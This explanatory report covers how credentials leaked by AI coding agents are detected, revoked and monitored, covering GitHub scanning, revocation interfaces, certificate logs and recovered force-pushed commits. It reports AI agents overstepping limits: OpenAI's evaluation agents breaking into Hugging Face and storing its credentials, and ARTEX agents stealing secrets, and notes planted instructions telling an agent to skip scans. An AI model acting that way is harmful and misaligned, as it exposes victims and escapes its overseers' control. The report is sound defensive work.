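Speed matters because a check before a push runs while the developer waits, and the old model was too slow and expensive for that. The new model cut the typical scanning time after a push by 86% and the cost of running the model by more than 98%. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, reports that it evaluates a batch of candidates in under two milliseconds. GitHub currently blocks only about 30% of the new secrets it detects and finds the rest after exposure. It expects the new model to more than double the number of secrets that push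 protection can stop.

The number of public pushes GitHub screened also grew by a factor of 2.84 in the two years to mid-2026, and the number containing a recognisable credential grew by a factor of 2.59. The share of pushes with a credential showed no detectable trend. On these figures, GitHub faces more leaks mainly because it receives more code, and the total resources needed to check every push rise quickly even if each check uses little.

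That cost limits who gets the protection. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) says alerts from the new model remain part of the company's paid security plans. Blocking at upload began as a private preview, and an administrator must enable it. GitHub plans to charge for each check, including those that find nothing. A hobbyist with a free account who lets an agent publish a database password therefore can't count on either the alerts or the blocking. The free scanning works best on credentials whose issuers made them easy to recognise.

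Another limit is that the new model checks only the strings that the regular expressions pick out, so it misses any password that no expression matches. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in IssueGuard.

### Scans that an agent chooses to run

Agents can reach GitHub through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which gives them tools for tasks such as opening an issue or editing a file. In March 2026 GitHub added a secret scanner to those tools. When a developer asks the agent to check its changes, the agent sends the code to GitHub, which returns a list of any secrets and their locations. The agent can then remove them before committing. The feature began as a preview for repositories with the paid security plan.

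On 17 November 2026, GitHub extended this scanning to its Copilot coding agent. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает*, reports that the agent can now check its own work using both the 500 or so known formats and the new password model. Developers who build their own agents can run the same check before the agent finishes a task. The check is off by default, uses paid credits, and examines only the current changes. A related option, described in GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), adds a comment to a pull request when a changed line seems to contain a secret. If the repository is public, the secret is already visible by then.

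These scans are useful because an agent that finds a password before committing can move it somewhere safe in seconds, and no one has to revoke it. But a scan that the agent must choose to run is a weaker backstop than one the host imposes, because it depends on the developer's instructions, on the agent following them throughout a long task, and on the agent acting on the result.

An agent that exposes a password is also likely to skip the scan that would catch it, because an agent that hasn't noticed the password in a settings file has little reason to scan the file. An attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads can also tell it to skip the scan. A check at the host runs regardless of what the agent has read or concluded.

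GitHub's MCP server has had such a check since August 2025. GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan everything an agent sends through its tools to a public repository and block any call containing a secret. The check is free and on by default, whatever the repository's settings. It also covers issues. The server blocks an agent from posting a recognised key in a public issue, but a person who types the same key into the browser gets no warning before posting, according to Rahman and colleagues.

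Users can override even this block, and it applies only to agents that use the server. Many agents work from the command line, where ordinary push protection checks their commits. GitHub also warned that the check would not stop leaks of data other than secrets, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan.

A deployer could reasonably use both kinds of scan, but both use GitHub's detectors for known formats, so they will tend to miss the same keys. The optional scan adds most for plain passwords, which GitHub's free block doesn't scan for.

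### GitLab and npm

Other code hosts divide the work similarly. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also runs Azure DevOps, whose list of credentials has the same separate columns for blocking, alerts and validity checks.

Rahman and colleagues describe GitLab, GitHub's main independent rival, as typically scanning text after it has been submitted or in the automated pipeline that builds and tests a project. A pipeline scan starts after the code has reached the server, so in a public project it can shorten an exposure but not prevent it. They describe GitHub the same way and omit its push protection, so they may also understate what GitLab can do at upload. A deployer using GitLab should check which scans its project has enabled.

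Package registries call for more caution. The push protection routes that GitHub lists all lead into its own platform and don't include publishing to npm, although GitHub owns npm. A developer can also exclude the agent's settings file from Git, which keeps it out of the repository, and still include it in the package. The scan of npm described earlier found live credentials in 33 such files, so any checks the registry ran did not keep them out. A dependable check for packages is to scan the finished archive on the machine that builds it, just before the agent publishes it.

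## Revoking a leaked credential before it is used

When an agent leaks a key on a public host, the host usually has to warn the issuer, and a thief may copy the key before the warning arrives.

### From the host's match to the issuer's decision

GitHub makes arrangements with credential issuers before any leak occurs. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, an issuer that wants to join supplies a regular expression for each type of credential, a test account that GitHub can use to generate examples, and the address of a web service that will receive reports. GitHub then searches public repositories and public npm packages for matches by default. If an agent publishes a key in a public npm package, GitHub can therefore still report it to the issuer.

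GitHub reports each match in a message with four fields: the matching string, the type of credential, the public web address where it was found (sometimes blank), and the kind of place it came from, such as a commit, an issue comment or an npm package. Anyone can send messages to the issuer's public web service, so GitHub signs its reports. The issuer fetches GitHub's public key and checks the signature against the message exactly as it arrived, because even a change in spacing makes a genuine signature fail.

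Checking the signature also keeps thieves from exploiting the replies. An issuer can reply to each report from GitHub with a label marking the string as a real credential or a false match. If it answered unsigned messages too, a thief could submit stolen strings and learn which ones were real.

The issuer then looks the string up in its own records. Finnigan's *Participating in the GitHub token scanning program* sketches a small program for issuers. It verifies the signature, puts the report in a queue and replies to GitHub immediately. It then checks the token and either warns the user or disables the token. A successful reply therefore doesn't show GitHub that the token has stopped working. The optional label doesn't show this either, since it covers only whether the token was real.

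GitHub recommends that issuers treat every secret it reports as public and compromised, but it lets them choose how to respond. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, they may revoke the secret, issue a new one, or contact the owner. If the leak is in a private repository with scanning switched on, GitHub alerts the repository's administrators and the person who made the commit, not the issuer.

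On GitLab, the process starts when a pipeline finishes a secret detection job. GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* describes the steps that follow:

1. A background program reads the scan report and asks GitLab's token revocation service which types of credential it can handle.
2. The program sends the matching credentials to that service.
3. The service forwards each one to its issuer in a signed message, with the address of the file.
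4. The issuer verifies the signature, deals with the leak and returns a status code.
5. If the code indicates an error, GitLab tries again.

Because of the retries, GitLab asks issuers to make sure that receiving the same report twice has the same effect as receiving it once.

GitLab's system covers much less than GitHub's. It works only for public projects on GitLab's Ultimate plan, and leaked credentials stay exposed longer when the pipeline is busy. It handles only four groups of credentials. GitLab immediately revokes its own personal access tokens and emails the owner. For credentials from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Postman, a service for testing APIs, it can only notify the issuer, and a company that runs GitLab on its own servers has to connect those three issuers by hand. Keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face aren't covered, so a deployer whose agent pushes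 to GitLab should plan to revoke them itself.

### Revoke, restrict or notify

An issuer that receives a report can cancel the key, limit what it can do, or tell the owner and wait.

Several issuers revoke leaked keys themselves. Anthropic does this with keys that GitHub forwards to it. GitHub (2023) announced a similar arrangement with the payments company Highnote, which revokes the token and then helps the affected user generate a new one. Immediate revocation works even if the owner is asleep or has left the company, and it protects customers who never knew the key existed. But everything that depends on the key stops working, which is especially annoying if the report was mistaken.

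Notifying the customer can shorten the interruption that a revocation causes. Paddle's *api_key.revoked* describes a message that the payments company sends to a customer's software when a key stops working, including when Paddle has revoked it automatically after an exposure. A deployer could use that message to pause an agent and fetch a replacement key, rather than let the agent keep retrying the revoked one.

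A restricted key still works but has fewer powers. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, for example, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes an experiment with decoy AWS keys that belonged to a role with a policy that denied everything. Thieves could confirm which account a key belonged to, but AWS refused all their other requests, and the logs recorded what they had tried.

Instead of revoking a real key, an issuer could restrict it, for example by blocking the creation of new users and machines while still allowing routine requests. This keeps a live service running, but the issuer has to guess which requests are safe. If the key is normally used to read customer records, a thief can still do serious damage with the remaining access.

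The argument for only notifying the owner is that the owner knows what depends on the key and can install a replacement before cancelling the old one. Postman takes this approach with reports from GitLab. But GitGuardian's retest of old leaks suggests that owners often don't act, although it doesn't show how many of them had received a warning.

Immediate revocation seems the better default for a key that an agent uses only in development, because interrupting a task does little harm. If the same key also runs a live service, there is a stronger case for restricting it or giving a short warning first. A separate key for the agent makes the choice easier, because the issuer can cancel it without taking anything else down.

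AWS and Google Cloud each decide whether to cancel a key that GitLab reports, so a deployer can't assume that they will. It is worth checking the current policy of every issuer whose credentials an agent holds, and making sure the contact address on each account reaches someone who can act.

### Submitting a found token to GitHub

GitHub's *Revocation* describes an interface for people who find a leaked token but have no connection to its host, issuer or owner. The finder sends GitHub a list of tokens found on GitHub or elsewhere, and GitHub revokes them and notifies their owners. GitHub can't reactivate a revoked token, so the owner has to create a new one.

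Anyone who has a leaked GitHub token can ask GitHub to revoke it without logging in, and GitHub rejects requests that include a login. GitHub requires only the token because someone who holds a working one could already do worse things with it than revoke it. To limit abuse, GitHub allows 60 requests an hour, with up to 1,000 tokens in each.

That reasoning is usually sound, but a token that can only read public statistics may be worthless to a thief and still essential to the service that uses it. Anyone who obtained a copy could take that service offline.

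Anonymous submission also means that the finder doesn't have to work out whom to tell. If xAI had offered an interface like GitHub's, GitGuardian could have used it on the first day to end the exposure described earlier, which lasted two months.

GitHub's interface accepts five types of token, including two that GitHub Apps use on behalf of users. A GitHub App is an add-on that acts on repositories with its own permissions. The interface does not accept an app's private key, which is more dangerous than a token because a thief could use it to obtain new tokens after the current ones were revoked. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked app keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

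### The Open Revocable Key Standard

Somebody who finds another company's key has to work out who issued it and how the issuer accepts reports. *This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes to solve this with an Open Revocable Key Standard (ORKS). It aims for every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found".

In the standard that OffSeq's *This Key Will Self-Destruct* summarises, each key would include information identifying its issuer, which software could use to find the issuer's revocation address. Anyone holding the key could submit it there without logging in, much as on GitHub. A key could also come with declared limits, such as an expiry date or a list of network addresses allowed to use it.

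Existing standards for revocation serve parties other than the outsider who finds a leaked credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how an application can tell the issuer to cancel a token that the application itself obtained. *Global Token Revocation* (IETF, 2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, would let an outside system request the cancellation of all of one user's tokens and block new ones until the user logs in again. This suits a company's security software, which can identify the affected user, but a stranger who finds a key in a public file often can't tell whose it is.

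ORKS would have the same weakness as GitHub's interface, since anyone with a copy of a key could report it to disrupt a service. The draft includes a quarantine mode to reduce this risk. Presumably an issuer would suspend the key first and let the owner restore it if the report was malicious, which would also explain the words "or dying".

The proposal is still a draft, and it can't help with keys from issuers that don't adopt it. Its sixty-second target also starts when someone finds the key. If a scanner takes an hour to find a key and the issuer takes the full sixty seconds to revoke it, the key is exposed for 61 minutes.

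### How quickly thieves act

The decoy keys directly measure how quickly a thief tries a stolen key. On 29 August 2026, one of hrbrmstr's fake machines gave 17 sets of AWS credentials to a computer in Tokyo that was searching for exposed settings files. Within ten seconds, that computer tried to use them to run Amazon's cheapest AI model. On 3 September, a computer in Brussels took another decoy key and made the same kind of request, again after ten seconds.

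This interval runs from the theft to the first attempted use. It excludes the time a thief needs to find a key, because these thieves had already reached the machine that supplied it. The keys also came from web servers rather than GitHub, and the same person may have been behind both thefts. Still, the experiment shows that a thief with a script can try a key almost immediately after copying it, too soon for anyone to read an email about the theft.

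ARTEX is an open-source framework that gives AI agents tools for penetration testing, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) reports that several hacking groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, have used it to speed up their existing work. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets applications use to log in.

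In one intrusion, the agent found such a secret in public code and signed in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account as the application. It then began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a service in which companies store passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that five minutes passed between the start of the search and the start of the data theft. Along the way, a batch of requests failed because the agent had used the wrong version of Microsoft's interface. It corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

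The five-minute figure shows that an attacker who starts looking can be inside a victim's systems before most companies could organise a response. The article, which GitGuardian sponsored, concludes that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. The figure can't establish that, because the secret may have been public for an hour or for years before the agent began to search.

The FBI gives a longer time. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

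| Evidence | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| hrbrmstr's decoy keys | Thief obtains the key | First attempted use | 10 seconds |
| Microsoft's ARTEX case | Agent starts searching GitHub | Agent starts taking data from Key Vault | 5 minutes |
| FBI alert | Initial targeting | Privileged access | Under 3 hours in some cases |

To judge a revocation system, we would want to know how long after publication a credential is first misused, but none of these intervals starts at publication. Slow attackers also remain a problem as long as old keys work. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October Microsoft saw a single network address signing in to other organisations' systems with stolen application credentials that nobody had revoked.

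### The chance of revoking a key in time

A simple model shows how much the speed of revocation could matter. Suppose that the time from publication to first misuse follows an exponential distribution with a median of m minutes. If the issuer revokes the key t minutes after publication, the probability that nobody has misused it by then is

P = 2^(−t/m)

If the median time to misuse is five minutes, the probability of revoking a leaked key before anyone misuses it is 2^(−1/5), or about 87%, when revocation takes one minute, and 2^(−12), or about 0.02%, when it takes an hour.

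The five minutes here is an assumption. It matches the length of the ARTEX interval, but that interval measured something else, so it is worth trying slower thieves too:

| Time until revocation | Median time to misuse: 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 89% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 0.02% | 50% | 97% |

Revoking leaked keys within a minute instead of an hour saves most of them if thieves typically take five minutes to use a key, but only about 3% if thieves typically take a day.

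The exponential distribution also assumes that a key that hasn't yet been misused is equally likely to be misused in the next minute, however long it has been public. With a median of five minutes, that chance is about 13%. Real thieves may behave differently. For example, a thief who searches GitHub every ten minutes can't use a key before the next search, so the issuer has a better chance early on than the model implies.

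The model also treats all leaked keys alike. If thieves instead looked for only half of them and never found the rest, about half of all leaked keys would still be unused after an hour. This is a good reason to revoke old keys even when the model predicts that they have almost certainly already been used, particularly as attackers get better at searching.

Revocation delays also vary from one report to the next. If an issuer revokes 90% of keys after one minute and the other 10% after an hour, then under the five-minute assumption about 78% are revoked before anyone misuses them. The issuer's median response time would be one minute, which would not reflect the slow cases.

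Finally, the model assumes that revocation takes full effect immediately and that only the first misuse matters. Late revocation is still useful because it can stop a thief from taking more, but it can't undo earlier theft. In the ARTEX case, the thief took from a store of other credentials, each of which would need to be revoked separately.

### The Ministry of Justice leak

The Ministry of Justice's record of its July 2025 leak shows where the time can go when people have to handle revocation themselves. The GitHub token worked for 149 minutes after the push:

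| Stage | Time of day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Until an engineer noticed the leak | 15:35–16:08 | 33 |
| Until the team identified the token's owner | 16:08–17:20 | 72 |
| Until GitHub stopped accepting the token | 17:20–18:04 | 44 |

Identifying the owner took longest, and it wasn't necessary for revocation. The request that finally worked, at 18:04, went to GitHub's interface for found tokens, which doesn't require the owner's identity. The team had based the request on an example in GitHub's documentation, but it worked only after they removed the login line. They then sent a harmless request with the old token and received the response "Bad credentials", which confirmed that the token no longer worked.

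If the team had known about this interface and how to use it, it could have revoked the token at about 16:09, 34 minutes after the leak. If thieves take a median of one hour to use a leaked token, revoking it then would have raised the chance of avoiding misuse from 18% to 68%. If they take a median of five minutes, the chance would still have been below 1%, because 33 minutes passed before anyone noticed the leak.

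The same file exposed credentials for a database and for a service account (an account that software uses). Nobody outside the ministry could cancel those with a single request. The team destroyed the database and the account, finishing at 18:33, almost three hours after the push. A team can do that only when it can rebuild the database or do without it.

At 18:25 the team began checking the audit log for unexpected uses of the token. The record does not include the result of that check or any report of misuse. The leaked file was compressed, which may have helped, since a thief searching for tokens in plain text would have missed this one.

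Removing the material took much longer than cancelling the token. The team cleared it from the project's history at 19:08, but the file stayed on GitHub's site until GitHub's support staff removed it at 12:34 the next day. The copy was much less dangerous by then because the token had already been cancelled, so it makes sense to revoke first and delete afterwards.

The ministry's follow-up list includes a written procedure for revoking tokens and a guide to clearing a project's history. Both take little work to prepare in advance. An agent's deployer could usefully add a list of every credential the agent holds, with its owner, what depends on it and the exact steps to revoke it. Rehearsing with a disposable token would reveal errors in the instructions before a real leak.

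### Credentials that expire on their own

A short-lived credential stops working at a set time whether or not anyone has noticed a leak. If an agent's token lasts one hour, a leaked copy can be used for at most one hour. This limit applies even to leaks that no outsider can see, such as a token in a private log.

Expiry is less effective against the fastest thieves. The stolen decoy keys were temporary AWS credentials, and a one-hour lifetime gives a thief who needs ten seconds plenty of time. Suppose a token leaks at a random point in its life and nobody revokes it. If the median time to misuse is five minutes, a one-hour token would expire unused only about 12% of the time, and a ten-minute token 54% of the time. If the median is one day, even the one-hour token would expire unused about 99% of the time.

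The agent also needs a way to get new tokens. If it keeps a long-lived password or a refresh token (a credential it can exchange for new access tokens) in the same settings file, a thief who gets that file can also get new tokens. The deployer can avoid this by keeping the long-lived credential where the agent can't read it, in a separate service that issues a new token for each task.

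## Watching public logs and public traces

Secret scanners detect only errors that leave a recognisable credential in a file. Some outsiders instead watch records of events, such as issued certificates, package releases and code pushes. These records rarely contain the private material, but they can show that an agent did something its deployer didn't expect.

### How Certificate Transparency works

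The most developed of these records covers website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities sign certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

Any authority that browsers trust can sign a certificate for any domain, so one careless or compromised authority puts every site at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates authorities have issued.

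transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the process:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate and proves control of the domain.
2. The authority creates a precertificate, a version with the same details that browsers won't accept, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
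4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps.
6. Monitors, which are services that regularly read the logs, alert a domain's owner when a new certificate names that domain.

Authorities take part because browsers reject certificates without timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three logs for longer ones. The logs must have at least two different operators. Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox has enforced one on desktop computers since version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

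Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required every authority on Chrome's trusted list to log the precertificate before issuing the certificate. The policy recommends logging the final certificate but does not require it.

### Checking that a log has removed nothing

A log's operator might want to delete an embarrassing entry. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree so that deletions can be detected. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make different data with the same fingerprint.

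Take a log with seven certificates. The log computes a fingerprint for each one, h₁ to h₇, then uses the hash function H to combine neighbouring fingerprints until only one is left:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₆₇ = H(h₅₆, h₇)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇)

The log signs the root and publishes it. Altering any certificate would change every fingerprint above it, including the root.

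To prove that the fourth certificate is in the log, the operator needs to supply only h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇. Anyone with the certificate can compute h₄, combine it with the other three in order, and compare the result with the signed root.

A similar check shows that no certificate has disappeared. Suppose a monitor saved the root, h₁₂₃₄, when the log had only four certificates. The operator now supplies h₅₆₇, and the monitor checks that H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇) equals the new root. If the operator had deleted or changed one of the first four certificates, the two values would differ. For a log of n entries, this proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 fingerprints, so 31 are enough for a billion certificates.

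The proof is useful only to someone who kept an earlier root. A dishonest log operator could also show one version of the log to a domain's owner and another to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust each log to some extent. Chrome's rule about different operators reduces this risk. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes another precaution, a program that continually checks whether logs are reachable, include the certificates their operators promised to add, and remain consistent. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to any problem within 24 hours.

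### Finding a reliable monitor

Most domain owners rely on a service to read the logs for them because of the volume of records. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a monitor had to process about 15 million new records a day in 2022, up from 6 million in 2018. These services may have faults of their own.

Sun and colleagues built a program that asks several monitors about the same domain, pools their answers, and flags any monitor that left something out. They tested six monitors with about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, mostly during a 52-day trial in early 2020, and found 14 potential flaws. Entrust's search, for example, was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" that a lowercase search for the name would have missed.

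Earlier studies had reported that monitors missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates, but that range probably overstates the problem. The founder of SSLMate, which runs the Cert Spotter monitor, wrote in the forum thread *Reliability of Monitors* that the researchers had read only the first page of Cert Spotter's multi-page results. The objection applies to one monitor and comes from its maker, but it is specific and easy to check.

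The logs have also changed since those tests. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large free certificate authority, would write only to a newer type of log from 30 November 2025 and close its older logs the following February. Monitors have to read the newer logs through a different interface. Chrome at first required at least one timestamp from an older log, partly to help monitors that hadn't yet adapted to the new interface, but DeBlasio (2025) raised the possibility of dropping that rule in *Discussion*.

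A deployer can test a monitor by getting a certificate for a harmless new name under its own domain and timing the alert. A sensible deployer would repeat the test occasionally and use a second monitor for important domains.

### Agent errors that certificate logs can reveal

An agent with access to a company's domain settings can obtain a certificate without human approval. The certificate authority's check should stop the agent from getting one for someone else's domain, but not for the wrong one of the company's own domains. For example, an agent told to set up a test shop might request a certificate for the live shop's address. The company's log monitor would report the domain name and the issuing authority, and someone could compare them with the agent's task.

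An unexpected certificate can also be the first sign that an agent has put a new service on the public web, but only if the certificate was issued for the service's own name. The logs will contain no new entry if the agent uses a hosting platform that covers all its customers' projects with one wildcard certificate (a certificate for every name under a domain).

The log can cause a leak when an agent requests a public certificate for an internal server. A name such as "merger-with-acme.example.com" could reveal a secret plan, and it stays public because nobody can delete log entries. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, let customers keep such certificates out of the logs until 1 June 2026. It advises customers with confidential names to use a private authority, whose certificates browsers don't trust by default. Deployers should tell agents to do this before the agents set up any internal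 servers, since a monitor can only report the name after it is public.

Certificate logs can't reveal most of the errors discussed so far, because leaking a password, publishing a screenshot or deleting a database doesn't involve a new certificate. When an agent does request a certificate, the log records a name and a key, but it doesn't show what the site contains or whether an agent or a person made the request.

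The protection also depends on the software that receives the certificate. Ristic (2026) points out in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap* that almost all software other than browsers ignores the timestamps, including most programs that connect one server to another, so an unlogged certificate would still work with that software. Ristic is chief scientist at Red Sift, which sells monitoring, but the 1.1.1.1 case supports the point.

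### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the IP address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into the numerical addresses of servers. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it was testing its systems and that the error occurred "when entering the IP addresses". An agent setting up a test could easily make the same kind of mistake.

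Fina submitted the certificates to the public logs, where anyone could have found them. The first public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates logs and runs a monitor that alerts its customers to this problem. It identifies three failures. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company had so many certificates that staff couldn't review every alert, and it had not built adequate filters. The alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its domains.

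The first reports did not get through either. Two people alerted Cloudflare through its vulnerability disclosure programme, one on 2 September and one early on 3 September, and staff misjudged both reports. The security team finally responded to a message on a public mailing list later that morning. After that, things moved quickly:

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| First certificate to first public report | Over 18 months |
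| First public report to the message that Cloudflare's team picked up | About 54 hours |
| That message to the revocation of the last certificate | Under 20 hours |

Faster revocation would have helped very little here, since almost all of the delay came before anyone read the entries. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within 33 minutes, so somebody there may have noticed some of the mistakes. But three were still valid when the news broke, and the oldest had been valid for more than three months.

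Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone used the certificates to impersonate its service. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but the lists used by Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not.

The discovery also involved some luck. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't check for log timestamps, so the certificates would have worked even if Fina had logged none of them. Chrome's 2026 rule would not have forced Fina to log them, because it applies only to authorities on Chrome's list.

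Ristic gives a second example. Somebody, allegedly German law enforcement, obtained a certificate for the chat service jabber.ru and used it to intercept messages. The certificate was in the logs, but nobody was watching for it.

A deployer can make the logs easier to watch by keeping a list of the certificates it expects and sending an alert only for the others. It can also publish a Certification Authority Authorization record, which lists the authorities that may issue certificates for a domain. Ristic recommends naming only authorities that have committed to logging everything. The record can also limit issuance to a particular customer account, so a deployer could choose an account that its agents can't use. All authorities must support these records, though Ristic cautions that the records are not foolproof.

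### Package feeds and signing logs

Package registries publish feeds of new releases, which can reveal that an agent has published a package nobody planned to release. A deployer can watch the feeds for its own package names, and a credential issuer can search the packages for credentials it issued. tl;dr sec's *Securing Vibe Coding, Finding Secrets "Oops Commits", Backdooring IDE Extensions* describes a Google tool that scans for leaked Google Cloud credentials in old and new releases on registries such as PyPI and the Java registry Maven Central, and in images on Docker Hub.

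An issuer that searches packages itself doesn't have to wait for a host to report a match. But Google's tool started with Google's own credentials, so someone else would still have to find a database password in the same package. A feed is also little help with private files that contain no credential, because it only shows that a release exists. Somebody still has to open the package and recognise what should not be there.

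Software-signing logs apply the idea behind certificate logs to programs. Laurie and colleagues note that the design can record any kind of data. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, runs a public log of software signatures that typically records a file's fingerprint and the signer's identity. If an agent signs and releases an unreviewed version of a program under its maintainers' identity, the maintainers could spot the unexpected entry in the log.

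A signing log stores only a fingerprint of each file, so it won't reveal a password inside a package. It also has no entry for a package that nobody signed. A valid signature shows that the file came from the expected account, so the wrong file can also have a valid signature if an agent publishes it from that account.

### Recovering deleted commits

An agent that notices it has committed a password may try to undo the mistake. The usual method is to move the project's branch back to the previous commit and force-push, which makes GitHub replace its copy of the branch. The project's history then looks clean, but Brizinov's *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* explains that GitHub keeps the deleted commit and shows it to anyone who has its identifier. The first four characters of the identifier are often enough, and there are only 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations to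 try.

Guessing the identifiers of removed commits takes a day or two for a single project, but a public archive makes this unnecessary. GitHub publishes a feed of events in public repositories, usually within seconds, and anyone can read it without logging in. A volunteer project called GH Archive saves the feed. When a force push only moves a branch back, the archived event lists no new commits but includes the identifier of the commit that the branch pointed to before. Searching for pushes with no commits therefore produces a list of work that people tried to remove.

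Brizinov collected all such events since 2020, retrieved the deleted commits and scanned them with TruffleHog. The scan found thousands of working secrets, and Brizinov earned about $25,000 in bug bounties for reporting some of them. One secret was a GitHub token with administrator access to every repository of Istio, software that manages communication between the parts of large applications. A thief could have used the token to insert malicious code into Istio, which many large companies run. Istio's team revoked it quickly after Brizinov reported it.

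Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, counts tens of millions of these deleted commits that are still publicly accessible. Most of them probably contain nothing sensitive, since developers also force-push to tidy up their work. The company and Brizinov released a tool that lets an organisation find and scan its own deleted commits. The method relied on the feed listing the commits in each push, so it is worth checking that the feed still does this before using it.

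An agent's report that it has "removed" a password doesn't show that the password is safe. Deployers still need to revoke it, even if the commit was public for only a few seconds, because a thief can search the same archive. Automatically scanning the replaced commit whenever an agent force-pushes to a public repository can help catch these leaks.

The event feed could help with some errors that don't involve credentials, because it records each new public repository and the account that created it. In the PixelLeak case, most of the screenshots were in repositories under employees' own usernames. A company that knew those usernames could have watched the feed for new repositories and looked inside them. The feed would not have shown that the repositories held screenshots, and it doesn't cover private repositories.

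### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was evaluating them internally and had not deployed them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that they ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype not intended for release. The incident is therefore indirect evidence about deployed agents, but it provides an unusually complete record of who noticed what:

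| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | Type of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an unknown party's agents | Its own security data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Unexpected behaviour in an internal evaluation | Its own security alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same credentials in both investigations | Private records that the companies compared |
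| 11–25 September | Outside researchers | Further details of the agents' activity | Public web links |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to recognize the activity as an intrusion. OpenAI dates the compromise to between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, so detection took a few days at most. Hugging Face's monitoring software uses language models to separate serious signals from routine ones, and several signals together revealed the break-in. The company reconstructed events from more than 17,000 log entries and revoked the affected credentials.

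Hugging Face learned in detail from these logs what the agents had done, but not whose agents they were. When it published its disclosure, it did not even know which model was involved.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July.

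The match depended on the two companies comparing private records. It is hard to tell how much Hugging Face's public disclosure helped, because OpenAI would presumably have reported the credentials it found even without it. The disclosure did give OpenAI a known incident to compare with its own. OpenAI acknowledges that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

On 11 September, three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found links that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. They and several other researchers told Hugging Face about their findings on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September. On 25 September they published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, along with more than 80,000 recovered pieces of data.

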